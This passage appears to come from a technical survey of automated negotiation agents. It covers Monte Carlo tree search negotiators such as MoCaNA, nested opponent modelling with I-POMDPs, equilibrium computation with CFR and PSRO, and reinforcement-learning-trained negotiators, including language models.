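Buron, Guessoum and Ductor (2019), in *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent*, designed a tree-search negotiator for factoring, in which a company sells its unpaid invoices to a funder below face value for immediate cash. The parties bargain over the amount, the discount rate, whose invoices to include and the number of days. There is no fixed deadline, and a supplier may break off suddenly because its customer has paid. Buron, Guessoum and colleagues (2022), in *MoCaNA, un agent de négociation automatique utilisant la recherche arborescente de Monte-Carlo*, tested the agent against more opponents.

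MoCaNA predicts the opponent's next offers with a Gaussian process and estimates its preferences with Hindriks and Tykhonov's Bayesian method. It assumes that the opponent accepts any offer that is better for it than the one it would propose next. The selection formula is

$$W_i = \frac{s_i}{n_i+1} + C\, n^{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i+1}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of offer $i$, $n_i$ its number of visits and $n$ the total number of simulations. New offers enter the tree at random, with every deal equally likely. The opponent models guide the rollouts, and the search records the payoffs of both parties.

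The agent runs about 50,000 simulations before making each offer, which takes three minutes. Its designers found that a random set of 200 deals usually contains one that is good for both sides, so they set $\alpha$ to 0.489 to make the search consider about that many offers ($50{,}000^{0.489} \approx 200$). Each candidate offer gets about 250 simulations, enough for 15 continuations, and each continuation gets about 17, enough for 4 more. The tree therefore becomes very sparse after three or four moves. The factor $n^{\alpha}$ also multiplies the exploration bonus by about 200, so $C$ has to be very small to keep the bonus from outweighing the payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1.

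The 2022 version of MoCaNA chooses the offer with the highest average of its utility if accepted and its search score, because the agent's designers found that the search underestimates the chance of acceptance. This makes the agent more demanding than it would be if it used the search score alone. For example, it prefers an offer worth 0.9 with a search score of 0.5 (average 0.7) to one worth 0.7 with a search score of 0.65 (average 0.675).

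The test domain had ten issues with ten values each, or 10 billion possible deals, and nonlinear utilities. In the tests without a deadline, MoCaNA did better than an agent that made random offers and a tit-for-tat agent. Negotiations with the random agent took 3.1 proposals on average, and those with the tit-for-tat agent took 34.2. MoCaNA also faced Nice Tit-for-Tat, which measures concessions by how far they move towards the deal with the highest estimated Nash product. These negotiations never ended, because MoCaNA did not concede enough and Nice Tit-for-Tat overestimated what it could get. Buron and colleagues call the result a draw because Nice Tit-for-Tat performed about as well as MoCaNA in a separate test against the random agent, but that comparison does not show that the two could reach a deal with each other.

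In 2022, Buron and colleagues tested MoCaNA against eight finalists of the 2014 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, in 20 negotiations each. The negotiations now had a one-hour deadline, which the finalists had access to and MoCaNA ignored. One version of the agent considered every offer. Another made and accepted only offers worth at least 0.8 to itself, and a third made no offer worse for itself than the best it had received. The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

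| Opponent | All offers | Minimum of 0.8 | Minimum set by best offer received |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentM | 35% | 15% | 10% |
| DoNA | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Gangster | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| Whale | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Group2 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| kGAgent | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| AgentYk | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| BraveCat | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Average | 38% | 33% | 33% |

Buron and colleagues report that MoCaNA beat half of the finalists when its minimum was the best offer it had received, but they averaged utilities only over successful negotiations. Including the failures would not change which agent scored higher in any pairing, since both get zero when talks fail, but it would greatly lower MoCaNA's total in a tournament. With a minimum of 0.8, its average over all 160 negotiations is at most 0.33.

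Buron and colleagues attribute the failures to MoCaNA's lack of time pressure. Its slowness may also have contributed. It took three minutes per offer, so it could make only about 20 in an hour and could easily miss a rival that conceded in the last minute.

The Gaussian process forecasts from time alone, so the simulated opponent can't react to MoCaNA's offers. MoCaNA also averages its hypotheses about the opponent's preferences into one utility function instead of drawing a type for each simulation. Its search therefore doesn't account for how much an offer might help identify those preferences.

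### Finding a deal among billions

Searching through future moves is a separate problem from searching for a good deal. Even an agent that knew both parties' utilities would have to find a suitable one among the 10 billion possible deals. Checking them all at a million per second would take almost three hours, and the competition also had a version with 50 issues and $10^{50}$ deals.

MoCaNA randomly samples the offers it puts in its search tree. If 1% of deals are good for both sides, 200 random offers have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% are, the chance is 18%, and searching further ahead can't find a deal that isn't in the tree. The tit-for-tat agent in the same tests drew 10,000 random deals and picked the one closest to its target utility. Gangster, one of the finalists, uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best deals it has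 found.

NB3, an algorithm by Dave de Jonge and Carles Sierra, uses branch and bound. It builds deals one piece at a time and calculates bounds on how much each party could still gain from an unfinished deal. If even the best completion would be unacceptable, the algorithm can discard all completions at once. Suppose there are ten issues, each with ten options and a weight of 0.1, and the agent accepts only deals worth at least 0.8. Once three issues have their worst values, the deal can't be worth more than 0.7, so the algorithm can eliminate 10 million deals with one calculation. The bound is easy to compute here because the utility is additive. When issues interact, good bounds are harder to find, and loose bounds eliminate few deals.

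Sunberg and Kochenderfer note that progressive widening works especially well when the search tries a set of preferred actions first. So a negotiator could use branch and bound to find a few hundred promising deals, then use MCTS to choose which to offer now and which to keep for later.

### Negotiating about moves in a game

So far, the agent has known the value of a deal as soon as it sees the terms. In some negotiations, it has to search to find that value. General game playing is the study of programs that receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and have to play it without further preparation. If the players can make agreements about their moves, the value of a deal is the value of the rest of the game with that deal in force.

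Suppose each of two players can help the other. The helper loses 1 point and the other player gains 3. Without an agreement, neither helps and both get 0. A program can value the proposal "we both help" by simulating the game with the other moves removed, which gives each player 2. In a long game the program can't work out such values exactly, but it can estimate them with tree search.

De Jonge and Dongmo Zhang used MCTS in this way in *Automated Negotiations for General Game Playing* (2017). According to Buron and colleagues, these negotiations had one issue with a limited set of values, such as how to split a dollar, and each player knew which deal was best for the other, so the method needed no opponent model and could use the standard selection formula. A 2020 follow-up, *Strategic negotiations for extensive-form games*, lets players make binding agreements before they move. It defines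 an equilibrium for such games, shows that the outcomes are more efficient, and introduces the Monte Carlo Negotiation Search algorithm.

*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies negotiations that consist of many small binding deals. In each turn, one party picks a partner and proposes commitments for the two of them. Parties can't withdraw commitments, and they receive payoffs only at the end, based on which goals the commitments have achieved. All preferences are public, so the game has no hidden types.

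MCTS chooses only the partner, and a separate calculation finds the best offer for the proposer among those that leave the partner no worse off. Both steps need an estimate of what an unfinished set of commitments will eventually be worth, and Benac and colleagues compare three formulas for it. One counts only the payoff from the current commitments. An optimistic formula assumes that a party will achieve every goal it likes anyway, so a new commitment matters only if it does harm. A pessimistic one assumes that the others will complete goals that harm the party whenever they lose nothing by it.

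The two formulas lead to different responses to an offer that Benac and colleagues call a poison pill. A proposer bundles a goal worth 30 to both parties with another that costs the partner 25. Under the immediate-payoff formula, the partner accepts because doing so raises its value from 0 to 5. Under the optimistic formula, the partner already counts on getting the 30, so it refuses because accepting would lower its value from 30 to 5. Refusing is better, since both parties have reason to agree on the shared goal later.

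In games with ten parties and strongly opposed interests, the parties' total payoff changed as follows compared with no negotiation:

| Type of game | Immediate payoff | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | +14.5 | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| Mostly harmful goals | +5.7 | +12.4 | −185.8 |
| Mostly harmful goals, with poison pills | −12.8 | +11.6 | −196.6 |
| Mostly beneficial goals | +46.9 | −260.5 | +53.7 |

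No formula was best everywhere, and the wrong one often did worse than not negotiating. The largest loss, −260.5, is very uncertain, with a standard error of 240. Benac and colleagues also used a language model to turn position papers from a climate-negotiation exercise into games with 22 parties and 45 goals. In those games, the pessimistic formula gained 26.6 and the immediate-payoff formula 18.9, while the optimistic one lost 82.7.

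Two reinforcement learners trained on balanced games with opposed interests ended about 45 below no negotiation, with standard errors of 26, while the immediate-payoff formula ended 7.6 above it. This is weak evidence against learned estimates, since one of the learners trained on only 250 playthroughs.

### When the simulated opponent is wrong

Extra simulations reduce random error, but they can't correct an unrealistic opponent. In the original two-price example, the simulated buyer accepts any price up to its limit, and at $p = 0.5$ the search values asking 100 first at 77. Suppose that 80% of real buyers with a limit of 100 refuse that price in the first round because they expect a discount. Only 10% of all buyers then accept, and the others buy at 60 a round later. Asking 100 first is really worth

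$$0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 54 = 58.6$$

which is less than the 60 from asking 60 immediately. A million simulations would only make the agent more certain of 77.

The agent can discover this kind of error by comparing predicted replies with real ones. The model predicts that half of all buyers will accept 100. If only 2 of the first 20 do, the model is almost certainly wrong, because under its prediction the probability of 2 or fewer acceptances is about 0.02%. A seller who has only one negotiation with each kind of buyer can't collect such evidence.

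The search can instead include buyers who wait for a discount among the types it samples. If it gives them the right share, it will value asking 100 first at 58.6 and choose to ask 60. But the right share depends on the seller's policy and may change once buyers learn that the seller now asks 60. Some systems therefore combine search with training that adjusts both sides' strategies towards an equilibrium.

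## Allowing for an opponent who reasons about the agent

When the buyer's limit is equally likely to be 60 or 100, the seller in the two-price example expects to earn 77 by asking 100 first, because it assumes that the buyer accepts any price up to its limit. But a buyer with a limit of 100 gains nothing by paying 100. If it thinks ahead, it refuses and buys at 60 a round later, for a gain of 40, which is worth 36 today at a discount factor of 0.9.

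The buyer is right to expect a lower price. Both types refuse 100, so the seller learns nothing about the buyer's type from the refusal. In the last round, asking 60 earns 60, while asking 100 earns only 50 on average. The seller therefore asks 60, which is worth 54 today. This is less than the 77 its model predicted and the 60 it would have earned by asking for 60 immediately.

A price in between doesn't help. A buyer with a limit of 100 accepts a first price $P$ only if $100 - P$ is at least 36, so the most it will pay is 64. Asking 64 and then 60 earns the seller

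$$0.5 \times 64 + 0.5 \times 54 = 59$$

which is still less than 60. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, derives the general condition for two types. It simplifies to $p > v_L/v_H$, where $p$ is the probability of the higher limit $v_H$ and $v_L$ is the lower limit. With limits of 60 and 100, the threshold is 0.60, exactly as it would be for a seller with only one round. At $p = 0.5$, the second round therefore adds nothing.

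### Why extra rounds can hurt the seller

With more varied buyers, extra rounds can make the seller worse off. Rawat calculates this for a seller with no costs whose buyers have limits spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller who could promise never to lower the price would ask 0.5 and earn 0.25 per buyer. Without that promise, the seller wants to cut the price for the buyers who remain, and buyers who foresee the cut wait for it. The table gives the seller's profit as a share of that 0.25.

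| Rounds | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 99% |
| 10 | 62% | 92% |
| 50 | 48% | 63% |
| 200 | 48% | 23% |

Very patient buyers cost the seller little when there are few rounds, because the deadline commits it to its last price, but they cost it a lot when there are many. The economist Ronald Coase conjectured in 1972 that a seller facing such buyers over many rounds would end up charging no more than its cost.

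A POMDP planner would not predict any of this, because its opponent model $M$ gives a fixed probability of refusal for each type, price and history. Here the probability also depends on what the buyer expects the seller to do next. If a buyer with a limit of 100 thinks the seller will drop to 60 with probability $q$ and otherwise ask 100 again, it accepts a first price of up to $100 - 36q$. That is 100 if it expects no discount, 82 if it thinks the chance of a discount is 50%, and 64 if it is certain of one.

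### Beliefs about beliefs

An interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, adds the opponent's expectations to the hidden state. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi developed it in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011). The agent still chooses its best action given its own belief, but that belief now covers the opponent's beliefs, preferences and abilities. Sonu and Doshi (2012), in *Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs*, define the hidden states of agent $i$ at reasoning level $l$ as

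$$IS_{i,l} = S \times \Theta_{j,l-1}, \qquad IS_{i,0} = S$$

Here $S$ is the set of ordinary states, and each member of $\Theta_{j,l-1}$ is a complete description of opponent $j$ at level $l-1$, including its belief, possible actions, payoffs and understanding of how the world works. The opponent's belief covers descriptions of the agent at level $l-2$, and so on down to level 0, where a party treats the other as part of the environment. Zeng and Sycara's "outguessing regress" therefore stops at a level the modeller chooses.

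Updating the belief takes two extra steps. The agent has to predict the opponent's next action by solving the decision problem of each opponent it considers possible. It then has to work out how each of these opponents would revise its beliefs after its latest observation. The second step is easier in ordinary bargaining, where both sides see every offer, than in problems where the agent has to guess what the opponent observed.

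In the two-price example, suppose that $p$ is 0.75. The buyer rows in the table describe a buyer with a limit of 100.

| Level | Party | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buyer | Accepts any price up to its limit |
| 1 | Seller | Asks 100, then 60 |
| 2 | Buyer | Refuses 100 and waits for 60 |
| 3 | Seller | Asks 100 twice |
| 4 | Buyer | Accepts 100 at once |
| 5 | Seller | Asks 100, then 60 |

The level-3 seller knows that nobody will accept 100 in the first round, so a refusal leaves its belief at 0.75. Asking 100 again then earns 75 on average, or 67.5 after discounting for the delay, which is better than selling at 60 immediately. The level-4 buyer therefore expects no price cut and has no reason to wait. The level-5 seller then faces the same situation as the level-1 seller, and the cycle repeats. At $p = 0.5$ the reasoning converges instead, because the level-3 seller asks 60 at once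 and reasoning at higher levels doesn't change that.

The best level therefore depends on the opponent's level, and a higher level is not always better. A level-3 seller that meets a level-0 buyer asks 100 twice and earns 75, while a level-1 seller would have earned 88.5.

### The cost of nesting

*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) adds a "curse of nested reasoning" to the curses of dimensionality and history, and notes that it makes both worse. Suppose each party has 4 possible types and, on the coarse scale used earlier, there are 286 possible beliefs about a party's type. An agent that tracks only the opponent's type has 4 hidden states. If it also tracks the opponent's belief about the agent's type, it has 4 × 286 = 1,144. If it must instead track the opponent's belief about 1,144 such states, the number exceeds $10^{24}$.

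One solution is to sample beliefs at every level of the hierarchy, which Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) do by extending the particle filter in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*. This makes the belief manageable but does not reduce the number of policies the agent has to compare.

Sonu and Doshi limit the size of the policies instead. They represent each party's policy as a controller, a small flow chart in which each node gives an action and each observation leads to the next node. The agent needs only one probability for each node of the opponent's controller, however many beliefs the opponent could hold. The algorithm improves the controllers in turn, starting from the lowest level, and keeps the number of nodes fixed. It can get stuck on a controller that no single change improves.

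This works because many beliefs lead to the same behaviour. In the two-price example, the buyer's estimate of $q$ could be any number between 0 and 1. But if the seller can ask only 60 or 100, a buyer with a limit of 100 refuses the higher price whenever that estimate is above zero, so two nodes cover all its responses to a first price of 100.

### Does deeper reasoning help?

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015), in *Negotiating with other minds*, tested reasoning levels in Colored Trails, a board game about trading. Two players each start in the middle of a 5 × 5 board of coloured squares, with four coloured chips and a secret goal square. To enter a square, a player gives up a chip of the same colour. Each step towards the goal earns 100 points, reaching it earns another 500, and each unused chip is worth 50. The players take turns offering to exchange chips, and each loses one point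 every round.

De Weerd and colleagues describe the levels as orders of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. A zero-order agent only learns which offers partners tend to accept. In one example, a zero-order agent with a score of 300 needs a white chip to reach its goal. Offering one grey chip for two white ones would raise its score to 900, and offering two grey chips for one white would raise it to 800. It prefers the first offer if that offer's chance of acceptance is at least five-sixths that of the second.

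A first-order agent puts itself in the partner's position. When the partner offers a trade, the agent rules out any goal square for which the trade would lower the partner's score. A second-order agent knows that its own offers reveal information about its goal in the same way. In the example, one of its possible offers would rule out five squares as its goal and another only two, so it can choose how much to reveal. It can also try to mislead the partner.

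In simulations, first-order reasoning had limited benefits, but second-order reasoning helped greatly because it let agents use their offers to communicate what they needed. People who played against these agents spontaneously used second-order reasoning when the agent was also capable of it. These results fit Johnson and Gratch's finding that joint points were highest when a program's offers made its priorities clear.

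Second-order reasoning helps here because the players want different chips and can both gain from being understood. In the two-price example, the players cannot gain by cooperating, and the buyer's foresight only hurts the seller. The benefit also depends on how much an agent can learn without such reasoning. De Weerd and colleagues cite a study of a simpler open-ended negotiation in which theory of mind was only marginally useful. Their later paper, *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (2022), identifies unpredictability as a condition under which it helps more.

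An agent that negotiates with people should also allow for their mistakes about each other. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences*, studied this in another version of Colored Trails. They built a model that separates what a proposer wants from what the proposer thinks the responder wants. They compared a version in which these beliefs matched responders' actual behaviour with versions that inferred the beliefs from proposers' offers, and concluded that people's beliefs about the other players were slightly incorrect. An I-POMDP can represent such errors, whereas a standard equilibrium assumes that each party correctly predicts the other's strategy.

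### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

An equilibrium avoids the cycle of levels by requiring each party's strategy to be a best response to the other's. When information is hidden, the parties' beliefs must also fit the strategies. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, define a perfect Bayesian equilibrium as a strategy for each player and a belief for each decision point that meet three conditions. No player can gain by deviating at any decision point, given its belief there. Beliefs follow Bayes' rule at every point the strategies can reach. Beliefs at all other points must be consistent with a single ranking of how plausible the possible histories are.

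The first condition rules out empty threats. Suppose the buyer in the two-price example threatens to refuse any price above 30. If the seller believes the threat, its best response is to ask 30, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But either type of buyer would gain by accepting 40 in the last round, so the threat cannot be part of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

At $p = 0.75$, with any price allowed, the equilibrium has the seller asking 100 in both rounds. Half of the buyers with a limit of 100 accept in the first round and the other half in the second. This division leaves the seller exactly 60% sure, after a refusal, that the limit is 100, so it has no reason to cut the price. If more buyers accepted at once, the seller would drop to 60 in the second round, and those buyers would have done better to wait. If fewer did, the seller could gain by opening just below 100. The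 seller earns

$$0.375 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 0.375 \times 100 = 71.25$$

compared with the 88.5 that a model with short-sighted buyers predicts.

The third condition matters when a party makes an unexpected move. If no type of buyer should ever make a certain low counter-offer, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero, so it doesn't determine what the seller should believe after receiving one. The seller might interpret the counter-offer as a bluff by a buyer with a high limit and hold firm, which would discourage buyers from trying it. If the seller instead took it as a sign of a low limit and conceded, buyers would have a reason to make it. A bargaining game can therefore have several equilibria that differ only in how the parties would interpret unexpected moves.

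### Computing the equilibrium

A POMDP solver can work backwards from the deadline because the opponent model is fixed, but in an equilibrium the best strategies and the beliefs depend on each other. Researchers have mostly resolved this mutual dependence for special cases. Nicola Gatti and others analysed alternating offers when one party's deadline is uncertain. In *Bilateral bargaining with one-sided uncertain reserve prices*, An, Gatti and Lesser (2012) analysed uncertainty about one party's reservation price and observed that no generally applicable algorithm existed. In *Solving Strategic Bargaining with Arbitrary One–Sided Uncertainty*, Ceppi, Gatti and Iuliano address the wider problem in which several of one party's parameters are uncertain, for which they knew of no existing algorithm.

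Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is a more general method, best known from poker programs. It goes through the game many times with a strategy for each player. At every decision point, it records each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. On the next pass, it chooses actions in proportion to their accumulated positive regrets. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee doesn't extend to bargaining, which isn't zero-sum because both parties lose when a good deal falls through.

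Rawat tested CFR on a two-round sale with a known solution. The buyer's limit is 100 or 200, and the discount factor is 0.5. The seller can open at 100 or 150, where 150 is the most a buyer with a limit of 200 will pay in the first round. In theory, the seller should open at 150 if the probability that the limit is 200 is above 0.5. The table gives the average over ten runs of 5,000 passes each.

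| Probability of the higher limit | Theory: chance of opening at 150 | CFR: chance of opening at 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 100% |

CFR matches the theory far from the threshold but not near it. Even where the opening price was right, the strategies were not yet in equilibrium. Across all settings, the players' possible gains from deviating totalled between 4 and 24, where a player can earn at most 200.

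The errors above the threshold may come partly from a tie. A buyer with a limit of 200 gains 50 by accepting 150 now, and the same by waiting for 100, so it loses nothing by refusing, but the theoretical solution assumes that it accepts. At a probability of 0.60, opening at 150 is worthwhile only if at least 83% of these buyers accept. A seller that faces a real buyer has the same problem, and can avoid it by asking slightly less than 150.

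Konicki and colleagues adapted counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) to find perfect Bayesian equilibria. Their algorithm calculates regret at each decision point as if play had already reached it, and updates the beliefs after every pass. It is proven to converge only in two-player zero-sum games. They also ran it on about 2,000 card-game models that were not zero-sum, with payoffs of around 10. The most a player could gain by changing a single decision averaged about 0.01, so the method can also work well in games the proof doesn't cover.

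### Combining search with a population of opponents

Tree search needs a simulated opponent, and an equilibrium method can supply one. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, built negotiators this way with a procedure called Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO):

1. Give each player one simple strategy, such as choosing at random.
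2. Simulate every pairing of strategies to estimate the payoffs.
3. Choose a mixture of the existing strategies for each player.
4. Train a new strategy for each player that does as well as possible against the other's mixture, and add it to the collection.
5. Return to step 2.

Step 4 is a POMDP because the opponent's strategies are fixed while the new strategy is trained. The hidden state consists of the opponent's preferences and the strategy it has drawn from the mixture. A neural network learns to estimate the preferences from the offers so far, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each strategy. Tree search then plans against opponents whose preferences and strategies are sampled from these estimates.

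The mixture in step 3 need not be an equilibrium. Li, Lanctot and colleagues also tried choosing the mixture with the largest Nash product. In a three-player version of Colored Trails, this rule brought outcomes closer to Pareto efficiency than any other they tested.

In a test of the method, people played a game called Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items that total 10 points, and both get nothing if they fail to agree within ten turns. Participants earned money for their points. In 483 games between people, players averaged 6.93 points each. The table gives the averages from 547 games between people and five agents.

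| Agent | Agent's points | Person's points | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play, without search | 6.50 | 5.86 | 6.18 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.49 | 5.14 | 5.30 |
| Competitive 2 | 5.54 | 6.00 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | 6.17 | 6.71 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 5.98 | 7.39 | 6.69 |

The two competitive agents, which the researchers had picked because they earned the most against other programs, earned the least against people. The cooperative and fair agents used the Nash product, instead of their own points, as the goal of their search. Only the fair agent came close to the average that people reached with each other, and it did so by leaving more for the person. The agents' own averages have margins of error of about 0.5 to 0.6, so the ranking by own points is uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a negotiator only by how it does against other programs.

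In *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Wellman (2026) run PSRO without a simulator, using only 500 to 2,000 recorded games. They train several models of the game on these records and penalise strategies that lead to situations where the models disagree, since disagreement suggests a lack of data. In a similar bargaining game, this approach tended to produce strategies closer to equilibrium than the other methods they tested.

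Konicki and colleagues used perfect Bayesian equilibria to choose the mixtures in PSRO. In a card game, this mostly worked better than using ordinary Nash equilibria. In a bargaining game with private outside options, neither was clearly better. They suggest that the more refined beliefs added little there because the players' signals often revealed the hidden information early.

### Why some good deals must fail

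Even perfect planning by both sides cannot secure every worthwhile deal. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them. They assumed that the two values are independent and continuously distributed over overlapping ranges, so neither party can be sure a deal is possible. If participation is voluntary, both parties act in their own interest and no outsider subsidises the deal, no bargaining procedure can guarantee trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

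Each party can gain by misrepresenting how much it values the item. A buyer who pretends to value it less pays a lower price if the deal goes through, but sometimes loses a deal that would have benefited both. A procedure could remove this incentive by rewarding honesty, but the rewards would add up to more than the total gain from the trade.

If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best procedure leads to trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. About 44% of the worthwhile deals then fail. These are the deals with the least to gain, so the parties still get 84% of the total possible benefit. The theorem does not apply to the two-price example, where everyone knows that the buyer values the item at more than the seller's cost, and asking 60 always leads to a sale. Where it does apply, a negotiation can fail even if the agent is well designed.

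### Safety against exploitation, or profit from habits

An equilibrium strategy is safest when the opponent can study the agent and adapt. In an early experiment with a simulated soccer game, cited by Rawat, a program that had learned one fixed way of playing won none of its games against a challenger trained to beat it, while a program that had learned to randomise according to the equilibrium won 37.5%.

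Soccer is zero-sum, and in such games an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent. Bargaining offers no such guarantee in general. In the Nash demand game mentioned earlier, with €10 to divide, demands of €7 and €3 are an equilibrium, and so are €3 and €7. If each player follows the equilibrium it prefers, both demand €7, the total exceeds €10, and both get nothing.

A fixed opponent model can earn more when opponents are predictable. De Weerd and colleagues cite SIGAL, an agent whose opponent model was fitted to data from people. When negotiating with people, it did better than both human players and agents that used equilibrium strategies. The people did not play equilibrium strategies, so a strategy designed for opponents who did was poorly suited to them.

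The two-price example at $p = 0.5$ shows what is at stake. Asking 60 at once earns 60 whether or not buyers think ahead. If a share $f$ of the buyers with a limit of 100 wait for a discount, asking 100 first earns

$$54 + 23(1-f)$$

which is more than 60 as long as $f$ is below about 74%. The seller risks losing 6 for a chance to gain up to 17. It doesn't need to know how each buyer reasons, only roughly how many of them will wait. If it sells to the same buyers repeatedly, though, they can learn that refusing brings a discount, and $f$ will rise.

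## Training a policy from play, including with language models

Tree search plans from scratch before every offer. Reinforcement learning does most of that work during training, when a program plays thousands of practice negotiations and adjusts its policy according to the reward it earns. This method needs no explicit belief and no formula for the opponent's replies, so the program can train against any opponent a modeller can simulate, including a language model. The quality of the policy depends on the practice opponents and the reward.

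### Learning from payoffs

Let $\pi_\phi(a \mid h)$ be the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ after history $h$, where $\phi$ stands for the adjustable numbers, or parameters, of a neural network. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, the program plays a negotiation, receives a payoff $G$ and changes $\phi$ in the direction

$$(G - \bar G)\sum_t \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

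The baseline $\bar G$ is usually the average payoff so far. Every action the program took in a negotiation becomes slightly more likely if the payoff was above the baseline, and less likely if it was below.

In the two-price example with $p = 0.5$, suppose an untrained seller opens at 60 or 100 with equal probability and asks 60 after a refusal. It earns 68.5 on average, which serves as the baseline. A sale at 100 is 31.5 above the baseline, a sale at 60 after a refusal (worth 54) is 14.5 below it, and an immediate sale at 60 is 8.5 below it. Opening at 100 therefore earns 8.5 more than the baseline on average, so the seller gradually stops opening at 60 and reaches the right policy without calculating what a refusal implies about the buyer.

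Learning this way is slow because the payoff comes only at the end, and good and bad moves get the same credit for it. Payoffs also depend on the situation. A gain of €30 is excellent when the zone of agreement is €40 wide but poor when it is €200 wide. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which several of the 2026 studies below use, deals with this by playing the same negotiation several times and comparing each payoff with the average of those runs.

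### Memory in place of a belief

A policy that sees only the latest offer can't distinguish a seller who has asked €115 for five rounds from one who has just come down from €130. A recurrent network can, because it carries a list of numbers $m$ from one round to the next:

$$m_t = f_\phi(m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Bayesian updating has the same form, since the new belief depends on the old belief, the last action and the reply. But here the agent learns the update rule $f$ through training, which favours rules that help it earn more. The memory doesn't have to contain a probability for each opponent type. In the two-price example, it only has to record whether the buyer has refused 100. Most current language models keep no such summary and instead reprocess the whole conversation before each message.

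The mix of practice opponents takes the place of the prior. If 90% of the practice buyers have a limit of 60, training will teach the seller to ask 60 at once, which is correct for $p = 0.1$. If half of the real buyers can pay 100, the seller earns 60 per buyer instead of 77. The mistake can't be detected from its sales, because both types accept 60. A Bayesian agent could fix this by changing $p$, while the trained seller has to practise again with a different mix.

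### What the agent sees, does and earns

*Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) is an early example of this approach for offers without language. Chang trained one network to decide when to accept and another to make offers. Each was an actor-critic, in which one part chooses actions and another predicts the payoff as a baseline. They trained against agents that concede on a schedule, agents that imitate concessions, and copies of the learner.

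Since the offers were continuous, the network produced a probability distribution and drew each offer from it. The wider the distribution, the more the agent explores instead of exploiting what it already knows. Chang found that a Cauchy distribution suited the task because its sharp peak and heavy tails lead the agent to make mostly offers it expects to work but sometimes try something very different. About 20% of draws from a Cauchy distribution fall more than three scale units from the centre, compared with 0.3% of draws from a normal distribution at three standard deviations.

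When a negotiation has a deadline, a learner that explores by refusing offers can lose the deal. Suppose a conceding opponent will offer 0.75 in the second-last round and 0.80 in the last, and the learner refuses 10% of offers at random to explore. Waiting for the last offer is then worth 0.72 on average, so the learner learns to accept 0.75, even though waiting would be better once it stops exploring. Chang compares this to a standard exercise in which a robot walks along the edge of a cliff.

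Against schedule-based opponents, his agents reached up to 80% efficiency when deciding what to accept and up to 90% when making offers. Against some imitative opponents, they got fairer results by making threats that a rational party would not carry out. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out such threats, but a trained policy's threats stay fixed during play, so they can still work.

Ordinary networks have a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so a policy trained on two issues can't handle a negotiation over five. Renting and colleagues avoid this by describing the issues and their possible values as a graph and using a network that can process graphs of any size. Their agent could then negotiate over problems it had not seen in training.

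### Fixed opponents, self-play and mixed pools

If the practice opponent never changes, the learner faces a true POMDP. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) chose a fixed opponent for this reason in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. They also wanted to avoid a known failure of self-play, in which two learners adapt to each other and settle into degenerate play. With a fixed opponent, however, the learner may pick up tricks that work only on that opponent.

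In self-play, the learner practises against itself, so its opponent improves as it does. But the problem also changes while it learns. In the two-price example at $p = 0.75$, each side's best response keeps changing as the other side adapts, and two learners can cycle through the same strategies indefinitely.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. In its game, a buyer and a seller each submit a price and a message in every round, and trade at the midpoint once the bid reaches the ask. The reward was the trained agent's share of the available gain. When the buyer was trained against a fixed seller and knew both players' price limits, the price fell by about 0.45 of the distance between those limits. When only the seller was trained, the price rose by 0.35 under one training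 algorithm and 0.47 under another. In the second case, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money. These gains were large partly because the untrained model negotiated poorly against the trained one.

Self-play led to an uneven split. When one model trained in both roles, prices shifted in the seller's favour and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. The total gain fell by up to 14% of what was available.

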